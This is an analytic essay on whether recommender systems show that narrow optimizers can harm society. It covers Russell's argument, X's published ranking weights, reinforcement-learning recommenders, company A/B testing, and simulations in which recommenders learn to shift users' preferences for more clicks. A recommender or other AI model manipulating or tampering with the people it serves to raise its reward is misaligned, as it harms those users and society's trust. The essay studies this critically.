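# Recommender systems as evidence that narrow optimizers can cause society-wide harm

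## The argument and its premises

A recommender system is software that chooses and orders the items a user sees, such as the posts in a Facebook feed, the next video on YouTube, or the rows of films on Netflix. Since the late 2010s, writers on AI alignment (the problem of getting AI systems to do what people want) have cited these systems as AI that already harms whole societies. The example matters to them because a recommender only picks items from a list and can't draft an email or plan a trip. If software that limited has changed what billions of people believe and do, limiting an AI system to one job does not make it safe.

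### Russell's version

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, gave the argument its best-known form in one paragraph of his book *Human Compatible* (2019), reprinted in Murray's *Algorithms That Change Us*. He wrote that the algorithms that select content on social media "aren't particularly intelligent", but they directly influence billions of people. Designers typically build them to maximize click-through, the probability that a user clicks on the items presented. Russell argued that the solution is to change users' preferences so that they become more predictable, rather than simply to show people things they like. A more predictable user will click on more items and so bring in more revenue. He added that people with extreme political views tend to be more predictable in what they click, so a click-maximizer gains by making people more extreme.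 Zach Freitas-Groff, writing as zdgroff (2021), called this "a pretty bold and surprising claim" in *Is there evidence that recommender systems are changing users' preferences?* Russell listed the consequences as the resurgence of fascism and possibly the end of NATO and the European Union. He attributed them to "a few lines of code" and asked readers to imagine what a really intelligent algorithm could do.

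He repeated the argument in late 2021 in the BBC's Reith Lectures, an annual series of radio talks. The New Statesman (2021) quoted him as saying that these algorithms have "more power over people's cognitive intake than any dictator in human history". Computing's *Social media* reports that he added that the algorithms don't know that humans exist, and that more sophisticated ones could manipulate people far more effectively.

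On a World Economic Forum podcast from about the same time, Russell explained the mechanism in more detail. The algorithm represents a person as a click history, which records the last hundred or thousand items and whether the person clicked on each. A learned rule, called a policy, uses that history to pick the next item, and training adjusts the policy to raise the long-run click rate rather than the chance of the next click. If some sequence of items turns a person into someone who clicks more, training favors a policy that shows that sequence. Nobody has to intend this, and Russell thought that the polarization was a by-product. He concluded that "the better the AI, the worse the outcome". Davis (2021), in *‘Yeah, we’re spooked’*, reported the same worry in the form relevant to narrow AI, that a machine can pose a serious risk without being more intelligent than humans at everything.

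Russell has expressed different levels of confidence in the mechanism in different settings. The 2019 paragraph reads as a statement of fact. On the podcast he said "we actually don't know the answer", because the companies don't share their data, and he called the available evidence suggestive but not conclusive. Two years later Russell (2023), in *Written Testimony of Stuart Russell*, told a US Senate subcommittee that "theoretical analysis and simulations suggest" that recommenders manipulate users, and he appealed to common sense to support the step from extremism to predictability. He also said that the companies' secrecy ruled out large-scale tests. Researchers have since published several. The simulations come from a 2022 paper that he co-wrote. When CITRIS, a University of California research institute, publicized that work, it dropped the hedge and said that certain recommender systems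 "try to manipulate" their users.

The idea appeared before the book, in *Unknowable Manipulators* (2017), which described a feed-curating algorithm that encourages some members of a social group to talk in ways that shut another member out, because a lonely person responds more to advertising. *Incentives for Responsiveness, Instrumental Control and Impact* (2020) restated Russell's claim as one about incentives. If a system's objective is clicks over some period, and clicks depend on opinions that the system can influence, then it has an incentive to control those opinions. The paper proposes rewarding the system instead for the clicks predicted by a model of the user's *original* opinions. The system then gains no reward by changing the opinions, provided the prediction does not take the change into account.

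### Terms and measures

Engagement means measured user activity, such as clicks, likes, replies, shares and watch time. Platforms use it as a training target or score because they can count it and because many of them depend on advertising revenue. It is a proxy objective, a measurable quantity that a system maximizes in place of what its designers or users want. In *If We Succeed*, Russell (2022) argued that catastrophe requires only a highly competent machine and people who can't specify their preferences completely and correctly. He was writing about general-purpose AI, which could quickly learn to do well in any setting where humans do well. A narrow system has one kind of task and no general abilities or open-ended goals.

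Much of the harm in Russell's argument is political, so many of the studies measure polarization. This can mean that people move apart on policy or that they come to dislike the other party's supporters. Political scientists call this dislike affective polarization, and it can grow while disagreement over taxes or immigration stays the same. They usually measure it with a feeling thermometer, a survey scale from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm) on which respondents rate a group. Someone who gives her own party's supporters 80 and the other party's 25 has a gap of 55 points.

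To compare effects on different measures, such as a thermometer and a knowledge quiz, researchers divide each effect by the standard deviation (SD), the normal spread of the outcome among people. If ratings of the other party have an SD of 20 points, a treatment that lowers them by 2 points has an effect of 0.1 SD. On a bell curve, this is a very small change for one person, enough to move somebody from the middle to the 54th percentile. But if everybody moved 0.1 SD toward hostility, the share of people more than two SDs out on the hostile side would rise by a quarter, from about 2.3% to about 2.9%. This is one reason why careful readers can disagree about whether the same small effect matters.

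### The five premises

Russell never set the argument out in steps. It can take this form:

1. The recommender is a narrow system.
2. It optimizes its objective strongly.
3. That objective departs from what people want.
4. Its optimization changes people's behavior or beliefs.
5. The change is harmful, and it reaches society as a whole.

Therefore, narrowness alone does not make an AI system safe.

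The argument concludes only that being narrow is not enough to keep an optimizer from causing society-wide harm, so a single real case would establish it. But that case has to satisfy all five premises at once. Proving that one platform optimizes aggressively and that people on a different platform grew angrier would not be sufficient.

Hardly anyone disputes that recommenders are narrow. The claim that they are strong optimizers is also fairly secure if it means that they use large models, huge amounts of data and many engineers, but more contentious if it means that their performance is superhuman. The claim that their objective departs from what people want is harder to establish, because there is no agreed measure of what people want. A commenter who worked on Netflix's recommender made this point under a forum essay by Ivan Vendrov and Jeremy Nixon. He was sure that people would prefer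 Netflix's suggestions to random ones, but he did not know how anyone would measure alignment beyond that. Another commenter replied that he had been trying to switch off YouTube's recommendations because they made him spend more time there than he wanted. Stanford HAI's *Your ‘For You’ Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026) describes a study in which X's feed algorithm wrongly treated outrage as interest.

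The claim that the system changes people implies a comparison with some alternative. Studies often compare an algorithmic feed with a chronological one, which shows posts from followed accounts, newest first. This isolates the effect of ranking from the effects of other features of social media, such as hostile exchanges between strangers. It is the right comparison for an argument about optimizers, but not for deciding whether social media is good for people.

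Harm also needs its own evidence. *Unknowable Manipulators* acknowledges that a manipulative strategy may benefit its target, as when a tired student falls for an energy-drink advert and gets better grades. A society-wide effect need not depend on changing individual users' opinions. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms*, Arvind Narayanan treats platforms as complex systems in which users, creators and designers all adapt to one another. He gives the example of US politicians who learned to be less civil because uncivil posts got more attention. This also affects voters who never use the platforms. Experiments that compare individual users are poorly suited to detecting such an effect, because both groups are exposed to it.

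### A strong version and a weak one

People attribute two different claims to Russell. In the strong version, the system learns to change users because doing so increases their later engagement. Some researchers call this user tampering. In the weak version, the system promotes whatever gets engagement now, and this selection causes harm even though the system has no strategy for changing users.

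A toy example shows the difference between them. Post A gets a click 10% of the time and leaves the reader unchanged. Post B gets a click only 8% of the time at first, but after twenty showings the reader has adopted its worldview and clicks on such posts 15% of the time. Over a hundred showings, A gets an average of 10 clicks and B gets 1.6 + 12 = 13.6. A myopic system picks the item *i* with the highest click probability *p*(*u*, *i*) for a user in state *u*, so it always shows A. A long-horizon system maximizes total expected clicks, the sum of *p*(*u*ₜ, *i*ₜ) over many steps *t*, where each state *u*ₜ₊₁ depends on the previous state and on the item shown. It therefore shows B once it has found the pattern. The strong version of the argument depends entirely on this effect of the items shown on the user's later state.

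Now suppose B is an outrageous post that gets clicks 12% of the time from the start. Both systems show it. Any effect B then has on the reader is a side effect, and the weak version is true without any long-term optimization. *A Primer on Ethics in Mathematics* (2026) states the weak version. It argues that YouTube-style algorithms often optimize for watch time and that morbid curiosity draws people to distressing material, so it is "to be expected" that the algorithms recommend more of it.

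Both versions depend on all five premises, but the strong version requires more demanding forms of premises 2 and 4. For premise 2, the system must optimize over a long horizon and learn how its own choices change people. For premise 4, the change in the user must be part of why the policy scores well. The weak version requires only short-term optimization, and the change in the user can be a by-product, or even just a change in behavior, such as lost sleep. It depends more on premise 3, because if what people click on now is broadly what they want, there is nothing wrong with showing it to them.

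The objective rewards clicks rather than predictability itself. A user who ignores every recommendation is perfectly predictable but produces no clicks. Russell's wording on the podcast, that the algorithm makes people "more susceptible to clicking", therefore describes the objective more accurately than the book's wording about predictability.

### The request for evidence

Freitas-Groff put his question to the Effective Altruism Forum in April 2021. He accepted that a sufficiently sophisticated system would change its users but doubted that current ones did. He reasoned that making people more predictable is hard, and that any gain from it would be lost in the noise and be much smaller than the gain from showing people what they already like to click. In the toy example, if twenty showings of B raise its click rate from 8% to only 9%, showing A is always the better choice. He also distinguished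 changing what people want from giving them information. Somebody who discovers a new channel and watches its other videos has not necessarily acquired new preferences.

The replies produced arguments and a few leads, but no demonstration. One commenter, reallyeli, saw no reason to prefer Russell's explanation to the simpler one that people click on extreme political content and the algorithm therefore feeds it to them. Freitas-Groff agreed. Another, SamClarke, objected that it doesn't matter whether a model radicalizes people "intentionally" if changing preferences is a good way to reduce the quantity it is trained to minimize. That objection to the word seems right, and reallyeli stopped using the word and asked instead what best explains why training selects this particular model. He guessed that even if extreme content did not make people more predictable, training would not select a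 model that showed less of it, because such content gets clicks in the short term anyway. He also proposed a test with the same structure as posts A and B: offer the algorithm one item that people are likely to click and another that they are less likely to click but that makes those who do more polarized, and see which it picks.

Freitas-Groff suggested giving one group a recommender and the other none, then putting both in the same environment and checking whether the first group had become more predictable. He expected a null result, and thought it would be interesting only with access to a real platform's algorithm and data at that platform's scale.

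Vendrov and Nixon argued in *Aligning Recommender Systems as Cause Area* (2019) that effective altruists should work on recommenders. They described feeds optimized for easily measured quantities "only weakly correlated with what users care about", and said the result was extremely addictive software that harmed relationships, reduced cognitive capacity and radicalized people politically. To estimate the damage, they started with the roughly 100 million years that users collectively spend on such systems each year and assumed that better-aligned systems would improve that time by 1%, which gave a million lost years of healthy life annually. The 1% was a guess, and Vendrov said he had very low confidence that the numbers meant anything.

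Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher, went through the links behind the list of harms. Two were news articles, which he disregarded on principle. One was a study of what users believed about Facebook's algorithm. The last was about phones reducing cognitive capacity, and he asked why recommenders should be blamed for that when email could just as easily be the cause. He was not convinced either that there was a major problem or that there wasn't. Vendrov replied that he had come to the same view over the previous year. In October 2021 a note was added to the essay calling the evidence for concrete harms "quite weak and speculative".

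Shah still disagreed with part of the argument. He had written elsewhere that recommenders, unlike the systems alignment researchers worry about, do not deliberately make plans in new situations. Vendrov replied that the small but growing share trained with reinforcement learning (learning by trial and error from rewards) could carry out complex new sequences of actions toward an objective. Shah doubted this and thought most such systems were better described as repeating what had worked before.

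The note also said that the essay's main argument did not strongly depend on the harms. That is fair, because Vendrov and Nixon mainly wanted to use recommenders as practice for aligning more general AI. The argument from recommenders to the dangers of narrow AI does depend on the harms, because without them recommenders are not an example of those dangers.

Several kinds of research have since taken up one premise or another:

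| Kind of evidence | Premises it bears on | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Published designs | Narrowness (1), strong optimization (2), the objective (3) | Effects on people |
| Models and simulations | Change in users (4), especially the strong version | Whether real users and deployed systems behave this way |
| Audits of what systems show | The objective (3), part of the route to change (4) | Whether exposure alters anyone |
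| Experiments that switch ranking on or off | Change in users (4), harm to individuals (5) | Effects that reach both groups |
| Experiments that alter what ranking favors | The objective (3), change in users (4) | Long-run and society-wide effects |
| Studies of whole platforms | Harm across society (5) | Whether ranking or something else is the cause |
| Company and court records | Strong optimization (2), the objective (3), harm (5) | How typical the disclosed cases are |

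## Published designs: what feeds are built to maximize

A feed's objective is easier to check than its effects on people, because engineers have to write the objective down. The large platforms publish papers about their recommenders, and X (formerly Twitter) has published much of its code. When Twitter first did so in 2023, Arvind Narayanan called the algorithm "a standard engagement prediction algorithm of the kind most major platforms use" (quoted in mjtsai, 2023, *Twitter's Recommendation Algorithm*). X is therefore a fair example of the general design, though its particular numbers are specific to X.

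### From thousands of posts to one feed

Running a large model on every post for every user would take far too long, so feeds work in stages. Bekavac and Mayer (2026), in *A Code-Level Audit of X*, followed those stages through X's 2025 release, which runs to about 615,000 lines of code. When a user opens the For You feed, the software does the following:

1. It gathers about 1,700 candidate posts. Some come from accounts that the user follows, and others from strangers whose posts match the user's interests and past interactions.
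2. It predicts, for each candidate, the probability that this user will like it, reply to it, repost it and so on.
3. It combines those predictions into one score.
4. It removes posts that are too old, already seen or apparently unsafe. Some of these filters run before the scoring.
5. It puts the remaining posts in order and slots in advertisements and other modules.

In 2023 a neural network called the heavy ranker predicted how a user would react to a post. It used several thousand facts about the user, the author, the post and their history, according to *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?* (2026). Bachini puts its size at about 48 million parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network), which is small compared with a language model that has billions. Its task did not include predicting what the user would be like next month, so it corresponds to the myopic system in the earlier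 toy example, which always shows post A.

The score is a weighted sum:

score = Σ *wᵢ* × *P*(action *i*)

Here *P*(action *i*) is the predicted probability that the user takes action *i*, and *wᵢ* is the weight on that action. The network learns the probabilities from data. People at the company choose the weights and can adjust them without changing the network.

### A worked example

ernests, in *Engagement Weight Calculator*, gives Twitter's weights for March 2023 as 0.5 for a like and 13.5 for a reply. Suppose the system has to choose between a holiday photo, which many people will like, and a provocative opinion, which fewer will like but more will answer. The probabilities below are invented, and every other predicted action is left out. The last row uses the weights that X published in August 2026, which keep the like at 0.5 but cut the reply to 5.

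| | Holiday photo | Provocative opinion |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a like | 20% | 4% |
| Chance of a reply | 0.5% | 3% |
| Score with 2023 weights | 0.100 + 0.068 = 0.168 | 0.020 + 0.405 = 0.425 |
| Score with 2026 weights | 0.100 + 0.025 = 0.125 | 0.020 + 0.150 = 0.170 |

The photo is five times as likely to get a like, but the opinion scores two and a half times as high under the 2023 weights and about a third higher under the 2026 weights.

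Some weights are negative. Landian News' *Twitter Updates Recommendation Algorithm Weights Under Elon Musk's Leadership* gives −74 for negative feedback, such as telling the app that a post is not interesting, and −369 for reporting a post. With the 2023 weights, a 0.35% chance of negative feedback or a 0.07% chance of a report would erase the opinion's lead over the photo.

The large negative weight on requests to see less of something matters for the claim that the objective departs from what people want, because people who make such requests are saying directly what they want. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?* welcomed the weight for this reason, though it would have preferred more explicit controls. But the size of the penalty depends on the predicted chance that the user will complain. A user who reads a quarrel and feels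 worse but presses nothing does not lower the post's score.

In *How Twitter's Algorithm Really Works*, ernests points out that the formula also gives every reply the same weight, whether friendly or hostile. If hostile posts draw more replies, the system will promote them. The published score is therefore good evidence that the ingredients of the weak version exist. The code doesn't show whether hostile posts do draw more replies, because that depends on how users behave.

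Twitter's weight for a reply was 27 times its weight for a like, but the ranking formula multiplies each weight by the predicted probability of that action, and likes are much more common than replies. If a typical post were 27 times as likely to get a like as a reply, the two actions would contribute equally to its score. The weights alone therefore don't show that Twitter valued a reply 27 times as much as a like. An outsider would also need the typical predictions to know which action contributed more in practice.

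### X's 2026 code and other platforms

In January 2026 X published a replacement for the whole system. In the accompanying notes, X described a ranker based on Grok-1, a language model from Musk's company xAI. Engineers had adapted its transformer (the type of neural network behind today's language models) to predict engagement probabilities. X also claimed in the notes that it had "eliminated every single hand-engineered feature and most heuristics" (quoted in helloai, *X just open sourced its algorithm*). The architecture is now much closer to a chatbot's, but the final score is still a weighted combination of predicted engagement.

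X released more code in May, still without the numerical weights, which followed in August. The unsigned *A Like Is Worth 0.5* gives the most detailed account of the August code, but it relies on an AI-assisted reading of the repository and so needs some caution. It reports that the model now makes about sixty predictions per post. Copying a post's link has a weight of 20, 40 times that of a like, and a report has a weight of −234. Each second the user is expected to spend on the post adds 0.004. The system starts with a few thousand candidates, keeps 50 after scoring and shows 35.

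X's system still adjusts posts' scores after the sum, though it had supposedly dropped most of its heuristics. The second post from the same author keeps 62.5% of its score and the third 43.75%, so that one person can't fill the feed. Posts from accounts that the user doesn't follow keep 75%. The software can lift one little-seen post by a small account to around fifteenth place, and a further step penalizes posts that are too similar to each other. These rules mean that X does not simply show the posts with the highest predicted engagement. The rules may reflect a view of what users like or a belief that a varied feed keeps people coming back, and the code would look the same in either case.

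404 Media's *X's algorithm feeds off ragebait and impacts Democrats more, study finds* reports that Nikita Bier, X's former head of product, said the algorithm had once favored replies but that "this is no longer true". The cut in the reply weight from 13.5 to 5 fits his account. But *A Like Is Worth 0.5* also describes a bonus of 15 for original posts when the poster and the user follow each other. For those posts the reply weight is 20, which is higher than it was in 2023.

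Other companies are also rebuilding their recommenders with methods from generative AI. Mark Zuckerberg told investors that Meta was "working on merging LLMs with the recommendation systems" behind Facebook, Instagram and Threads, in remarks that Bekavac and Mayer quote. TikTok's *X-Rec Technical Report* (2026), which is unrelated to the company X, describes a new way to gather candidate videos. The system represents each video as a point in a mathematical space where similar videos are close together. An older method turns a user's history into one point, or a few, and fetches the nearest videos. Someone who likes both cookery and motorbikes may then get a point between the two that is not near any videos she wants. X-Rec generates many points from a learned distribution, so some can fall near cookery and others near motorbikes. It is better at finding what a user will watch next, which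 is still its target.

### What published code leaves out

Twitter said in 2023 that its code release would let outsiders "determine, with reasonable accuracy, what will probably be shown to users". Bekavac and Mayer tested this on the 2025 version. They traced the information in the finished timeline back through the code, checking that the live system could reach each piece of code. Thirteen traces ended at something missing from the release, such as a model, an outside service, a list of labels or a setting. The parts that filter and rank posts were among the hardest to inspect. For some, the code showed only a call to another program and what it returned, and for others it showed only a name.

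Those thirteen gaps are in the older release. The August 2026 release is 10 to 15 times larger than the previous one and includes the signal weights, according to Business Standard's *X opens algorithm to public that determines how posts are ranked, filtered*. X still withholds the systems that use Grok to predict whether a post breaks its rules, saying spammers would exploit them.

Even complete code doesn't show which posts the model predicts people will reply to. The weights show how much a predicted reply counts, but the model learned to make those predictions from data, and a reader can't find what it learned by going through the program. A researcher quoted in Leibniz-HBI's *Code of X's Algorithm Published* (2026) argued that Musk no longer needs to have a political slant written into the code, because the AI has learned that anger keeps people on the platform. That may be right, but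 reading the published code can't settle it. Testing the claim requires looking at the posts that users receive.

Published numbers also become outdated. Twitter changed its weights file soon after the first release. Bekavac and Mayer found 2023 code still in the 2025 repository although the live system no longer used it, so a careless reader could have analyzed settings that had no effect. Outsiders also cannot confirm that the public code is the code that runs. Musk promised in July 2026 to invite outside reviewers to check this, according to TechNews' *馬斯克：X 全面開源，貼文推薦演算法完全公開* (2026).

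### How far ahead the systems look

To optimize over a long horizon, as the strong version requires, engineers usually turn to reinforcement learning. It maximizes a discounted sum of rewards:

*r*₀ + *γr*₁ + *γ*²*r*₂ + …

The discount factor *γ* lies between 0 and 1 and sets how much later rewards count. With *γ* = 0.9, a reward ten steps away counts for 35% of its value, and one fifty steps away for about 0.5%. With *γ* = 0, the system is myopic and counts only the immediate reward.

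Facebook did deploy a system of this kind, for notifications rather than for the feed. Gauci, Conti and colleagues (2018) explain in *Horizon* that Facebook had used a weighted sum of predicted reactions to decide which notifications to send, which missed effects that appeared long after the decision. For each candidate notification, the replacement estimates the total future reward from sending it and from dropping it, and sends it if the first exceeds the second by enough. The reward counts interactions and activity on Facebook, minus a penalty for each notification sent. Engineers retrained the model every day on tens of millions of examples from the people it was serving.

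In a live test, the new system matched the old one at first and soon beat it. Gauci and colleagues report "a significant improvement in activity and meaningful interactions" for certain types of notification. A similar model for people who manage Facebook pages raised daily, weekly and monthly measures of activity. Gauci and colleagues do not give the size of these gains, the discount factor or the length of the horizon, though the training data for page managers covered several weeks. Their offline estimate for one Facebook dataset put the new policy's total reward at 1.5 to 1.8 times that of the old one.

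One of their tools bears directly on Russell's argument. Before training, it checks whether the system's actions change the user's recorded state, and whether any part of the state that they change also predicts reward. If no part passes both tests, looking ahead gains nothing and a simpler method will do. The same condition makes user tampering increase reward in the toy example, and Facebook's engineers had software to look for it. The condition is weak, though, because the relevant part of the state could be just the number of notifications a person has had today. Gauci and colleagues measured activity and do not report whether anybody's preferences or opinions changed.

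YouTube applied reinforcement learning to video recommendations using REINFORCE, a method that makes a choice more likely if high rewards followed it in the past. But the past data come from an older recommender that showed some items more often than others. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) illustrates the problem with a simulation of ten items, where item 1 is worth 1 point and item 10 is worth 10. The old recommender showed the worst items most often. A new recommender that learned from its records without correcting for this favored the middle of the range and chose the best item less than 5% of the time. With a correction for how often the old recommender had shown each item, the new one found the best item.

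Matveev, Baikalov and colleagues (2026) note in *Session-Level Optimization for Large-Scale Retrieval using REINFORCE with Multi-Step Off-Policy Correction* that earlier work applies that correction to only one step. A learner of this kind can credit a single video with the viewing that followed it, but it should be much worse at judging a long series of videos that the old recommender hardly ever showed in that order, such as twenty showings of post B in a row.

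Matveev and colleagues, who work at the Russian social media company VK, say that recommenders usually optimize immediate feedback such as clicks. They conclude that reinforcement learning trains OneRec, a recent, large system deployed by the Chinese short-video company Kuaishou, to match an existing ranker's scores "rather than optimize long-term reward". So the growing share of recommenders trained with reinforcement learning, which Vendrov cited against Shah, overstates how many optimize long-term reward.

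Matveev and colleagues' own method goes further. It treats a listening session on a music service as one long decision, with a reward for each like and a smaller reward for the fraction of the track played. Before choosing a track, it can also simulate the user's responses to upcoming tracks and pick the option with the highest predicted total reward. This is a simple form of planning, something Shah had doubted recommenders did. But the team tested it only offline, on a public dataset, with a second model standing in for the listeners. They also set *γ* to 0.9, so the method gives almost no weight to anything beyond the next few dozen songs.

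### Live tests as an outer loop

A company can optimize over months even if its ranking model predicts only the next click. Engineers give a new version of the feed to a random sample of users and leave everyone else on the old one. After a few days or weeks, they compare the two groups, keep the version that did better and start again. This testing forms an outer loop around the ranking model, which picks posts by their score. Engineers use the tests to choose the weights, the models and the sources of candidate posts, and they can judge these by any measure, including how many people are still using the app a month later.

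Suppose a higher reply weight gets people into the habit of arguing, and the habit brings them back more often in week six. The ranking model contains nothing about habits, but an eight-week test would still record the extra visits, and the team would keep the new weight, quite possibly without learning why it worked. A platform can thus change its users because the change increases visits, as the strong version predicts, even though its ranking model is entirely myopic.

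Published papers show parts of this loop. YouTube's engineers tested three versions of their REINFORCE recommender in sequence, and each new version became the baseline that the next had to beat. Facebook judged its notification system partly on monthly activity. TikTok's *X-Rec Technical Report* states that two launches raised engagement with one category of video by 4.1484% and general engagement by 0.0111%. The second figure is about one extra interaction in every 9,000, and a hundred gains of that size would compound to about 1.1%. Changes to the weights, such as Facebook's 2018 ranking change, can go through the same kind of test.

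The outer loop is less precise than reinforcement learning. Each test produces a few numbers about a whole version of the feed, so it can't reveal which series of posts would change one person. A two-week test can't detect an effect that takes six weeks to appear, and it can't fully capture effects that spread to people who still have the old feed.

It also complicates the claim that a narrow system is responsible. The optimizer in the outer loop is a company, whose staff choose what to measure and can overrule the result, and a company isn't narrow in the sense of the first premise. The staff could also use the loop to protect users. If a test shows that a change makes people complain more or leave, the engineers can drop it, provided they measure those things and run the test long enough to see them.

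## Models and simulations: can a recommender learn to change its users?

Researchers have used simulated users to study whether maximizing a feed's objective would lead a system to change its users, which can't be determined from the objective alone. They can set the simulated users' preferences at the start, alter them by a known rule and measure them at the end, which is impossible with real people, but they have to make up the rule.

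### Why looking ahead can pay

The example of posts A and B showed that a system that looks ahead can benefit from a taste acquired over twenty showings. How far ahead it has to look depends on how fast the taste develops. Suppose a recommender will show one user ten posts and can choose between mild and extreme content. She always clicks on mild content with probability 0.5, so ten mild posts bring 5.0 clicks on average. She clicks on extreme content with probability 0.4 for the first three showings, then with probability 0.8 because she has acquired a taste for it. Ten extreme posts bring 3 × 0.4 + 7 × 0.8 = 6.8 clicks on average.

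A myopic system compares 0.5 with 0.4 and shows the mild post. This doesn't change the user, so the system makes the same choice for all ten posts. A long-horizon system shows extreme content from the start. Looking five posts ahead is enough, because extreme content then gets 2.8 clicks and mild content gets 2.5, whereas over four posts they tie at 2.0. With discounting over all ten posts, the system chooses extreme content for any *γ* above about 0.64. But it has to learn the pattern from data, so somebody must already have seen extreme content at least four times.

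If she instead clicks on extreme content with probability 0.55, rather than 0.4, for the first three showings, the total rises to 7.25 and the long-horizon system still picks it. The myopic system now picks it too, because 0.55 is more than 0.5. The two systems produce identical feeds and leave the user in the same state, although the change in her tastes made no difference to the myopic system's choice. An observer who sees only the feed, or only the user, can't tell strategy from selection. To separate them, the observer would have to know what each system would show a user whose tastes never changed. The long-horizon system would return to mild content with the original numbers, but with the new ones both systems would still show extreme content.

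### How a training method can reveal an incentive

*Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) introduced the term "auto-induced distributional shift" for a change in an algorithm's incoming data caused by the algorithm's own behavior. A recommender can cause such a shift by changing what its users like or by changing which kinds of people keep using it. For example, an outlet that publishes inflammatory articles can lose its moderate readers without changing anybody's mind, and the remaining audience may then be easier to predict.

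A system that could score better by causing such a shift may never learn to do so if its training doesn't connect its actions with their later effects. Krueger and colleagues call such an incentive hidden, and they mainly wanted to know whether an innocent-looking change to the training method could reveal it.

Krueger and colleagues tested this with a game in which a program plays each round against its own previous move. Cooperating lowers the program's score by half a point in the current round and raises it by a full point in the next. A program trained to maximize only its current-round score should therefore never cooperate, and with ordinary training it almost never did. The researchers then added population-based training, which trains many copies of a program side by side and at intervals overwrites the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. With large populations, the programs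 often learned to cooperate. Each copy was still optimizing only the current round, but the copying step favored programs whose scores were higher because they had cooperated earlier.

This supports the idea that an outer loop, such as a company's live tests, can find strategies that the inner system's training does not reward. But population-based training is a much more powerful outer loop than a company's tests, because it copies the winners' learned parameters directly, as often as every few steps.

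One of the control experiments suggests that keeping systems myopic may not avoid the problem. Krueger and colleagues trained a program by Q-learning, a method that estimates the value of each action and usually takes the best one, with *γ* set to 0 and no outer loop. In three of five runs, it still cooperated 80 to 90% of the time. A program that seldom changes its move has usually cooperated in the previous round when it cooperates in this one, so cooperation coincides with high rewards and the program overestimates the value of cooperating. A myopic recommender could make a similar mistake if it credited extreme posts with clicks from people whom earlier extreme posts had won over.

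The team also built a toy news site with several types of simulated readers. The recommender chooses which type of article to put at the top, and the reader clicks on something. Seeing an article at the top always increases that type of reader's interest in its topic, but readers who dislike the top article become less likely to return. Over 20 matched trials, recommenders with population-based training became accurate sooner than those with ordinary training, and both their readership and its interests changed faster. After a few hundred steps, the site typically had only one type of reader left. The extra shift appeared only among recommenders that were more than 60% accurate. Below that, population-based training produced less shift than ordinary training, which suggests that a system has to be fairly accurate before this incentive affects it.

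Krueger and colleagues stress that shift occurs in this environment "by construction", so the experiment measures only how much the training method adds. They scored recommenders on how accurately the systems predicted clicks, so losing an unpredictable reader improved the score. This matches the situation in Russell's book, where predictability itself is rewarded. But a platform that earns money from clicks would do badly if it drove away every type of reader but one.

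### User tampering: a definition and a simulation

*User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* (Kasirzadeh and Evans, 2023) begins with the example of two students, Alice and Bob, who have both clicked on the same three articles about student politics. Alice clicked because politics interests her, and Bob because his friends are in the photos. The recommender has identical records for them, but Alice is more likely to click on an article about federal politics. An accurate model of the process therefore has to include the user's opinions, which the system can't see.

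They drew that picture as a causal influence diagram, in which arrows show what affects what. One route runs from the recommendation to the user's recorded response and then to the reward. This is the intended route, in which the system earns clicks by showing people what they like. But another runs:

recommendation → user's opinions → later clicks → reward

Kasirzadeh and Evans call user tampering *learnable* if the system can increase its expected reward by this second route. Tampering can be learnable whether or not a particular system does it. A system *exploits* user tampering if, in at least one situation, it recommends something different from what it would have recommended after the same training in a world where recommendations did not affect preferences. By this definition, the long-horizon system in the ten-post example exploits tampering when extreme content starts at 0.4 but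 not when it starts at 0.55. The definition also covers welcome changes, such as when a language app shows dull grammar videos first because they make the later ones more enjoyable.

Kasirzadeh and Evans simulated a recommender that offers a user 30 political articles in a row, each from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source. The simulation had five users. The "strong left" user, for example, initially clicks on 40% of left-wing articles and 10% of the others. Whenever a left-wing user sees a right-wing article, her chance of clicking on left-wing articles goes up by a random factor, to a maximum of 75%. The same happens in reverse to right-wing users. This effect is a greatly simplified version of a finding by Christopher Bail and colleagues that exposure to opposing views on social media can increase polarization.

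They trained a recommender by Q-learning with *γ* = 0.999, so that later clicks counted almost as much as immediate ones, and ran it 10,000 times on each user. In the first quarter of each run, it showed left-wing users mostly left-wing and centrist articles, which revealed their leaning. In the second quarter it showed them mainly right-wing articles, which they rarely clicked on. In the second half it switched to left-wing articles, which they did click on. It did the opposite with right-wing users. The centrist user, to whom the assumed effect doesn't apply, got mostly centrist articles. The three stages also appeared with new users who had not been used in training.

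Rough arithmetic shows why this increased clicks. If the strong-left user never changed, 30 left-wing articles would bring 12 clicks. If seven right-wing articles were enough to raise her click rate to the 75% ceiling, the total would be 7 × 0.1 + 23 × 0.75, or about 18. Few real interventions on political behavior have an effect close to that size.

Kasirzadeh and Evans's recommender had a much smaller advantage over a simpler system, which picks sources at random for the first ten articles and then sticks to whichever has done best. The two earned similar rewards. Kasirzadeh and Evans find this more worrying, because training kept converging on tampering even though other policies were about as good. The result also fits Freitas-Groff's suspicion that the gain from changing people is small compared with the gain from finding out what they like. The comparison isn't clean, though, because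 about a third of the simpler system's random articles come from the side that a partisan user opposes, which polarizes her by accident. Training their recommender on users who can't change would have tested their definition directly, but they don't report doing so.

Sparr (2022) built on this work in his master's thesis, *Explicit User Manipulation in Reinforcement Learning Based Recommender Systems*, by deliberately rewarding simulated recommenders for changing users' beliefs. He was concerned about what a platform's owner might one day attempt. He says the thesis isn't meant to prove that such manipulation is happening, or even that it is possible with present methods.

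### Measuring the shift against a baseline

A change in someone's preferences isn't automatically a harm, so a simulation also needs a standard for judging the change. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan, Russell and a colleague, 2022) proposed one.

In their model, a user's preferences at time *t* are a vector *u*ₜ and each item is a vector *x*ₜ. The item's value to the user is the product *u*ₜᵀ*x*ₜ, which is high if the two vectors point the same way, zero if they are at right angles and negative if they point in opposite directions. The user chooses from a list of items with some randomness, favoring those of higher value. Her preferences then shift according to a rule adapted from economics, in which people drift toward the preferences their options most easily satisfy. Someone who eats in the same canteen every day and gradually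 comes to like its food behaves roughly this way.

The team also made users choose less randomly in two regions of preference space. Less random users pick the items that suit them more reliably, so a recommender can earn more by moving people into those regions. Russell's idea that predictable people are more profitable is therefore an assumption of the simulation, not a finding.

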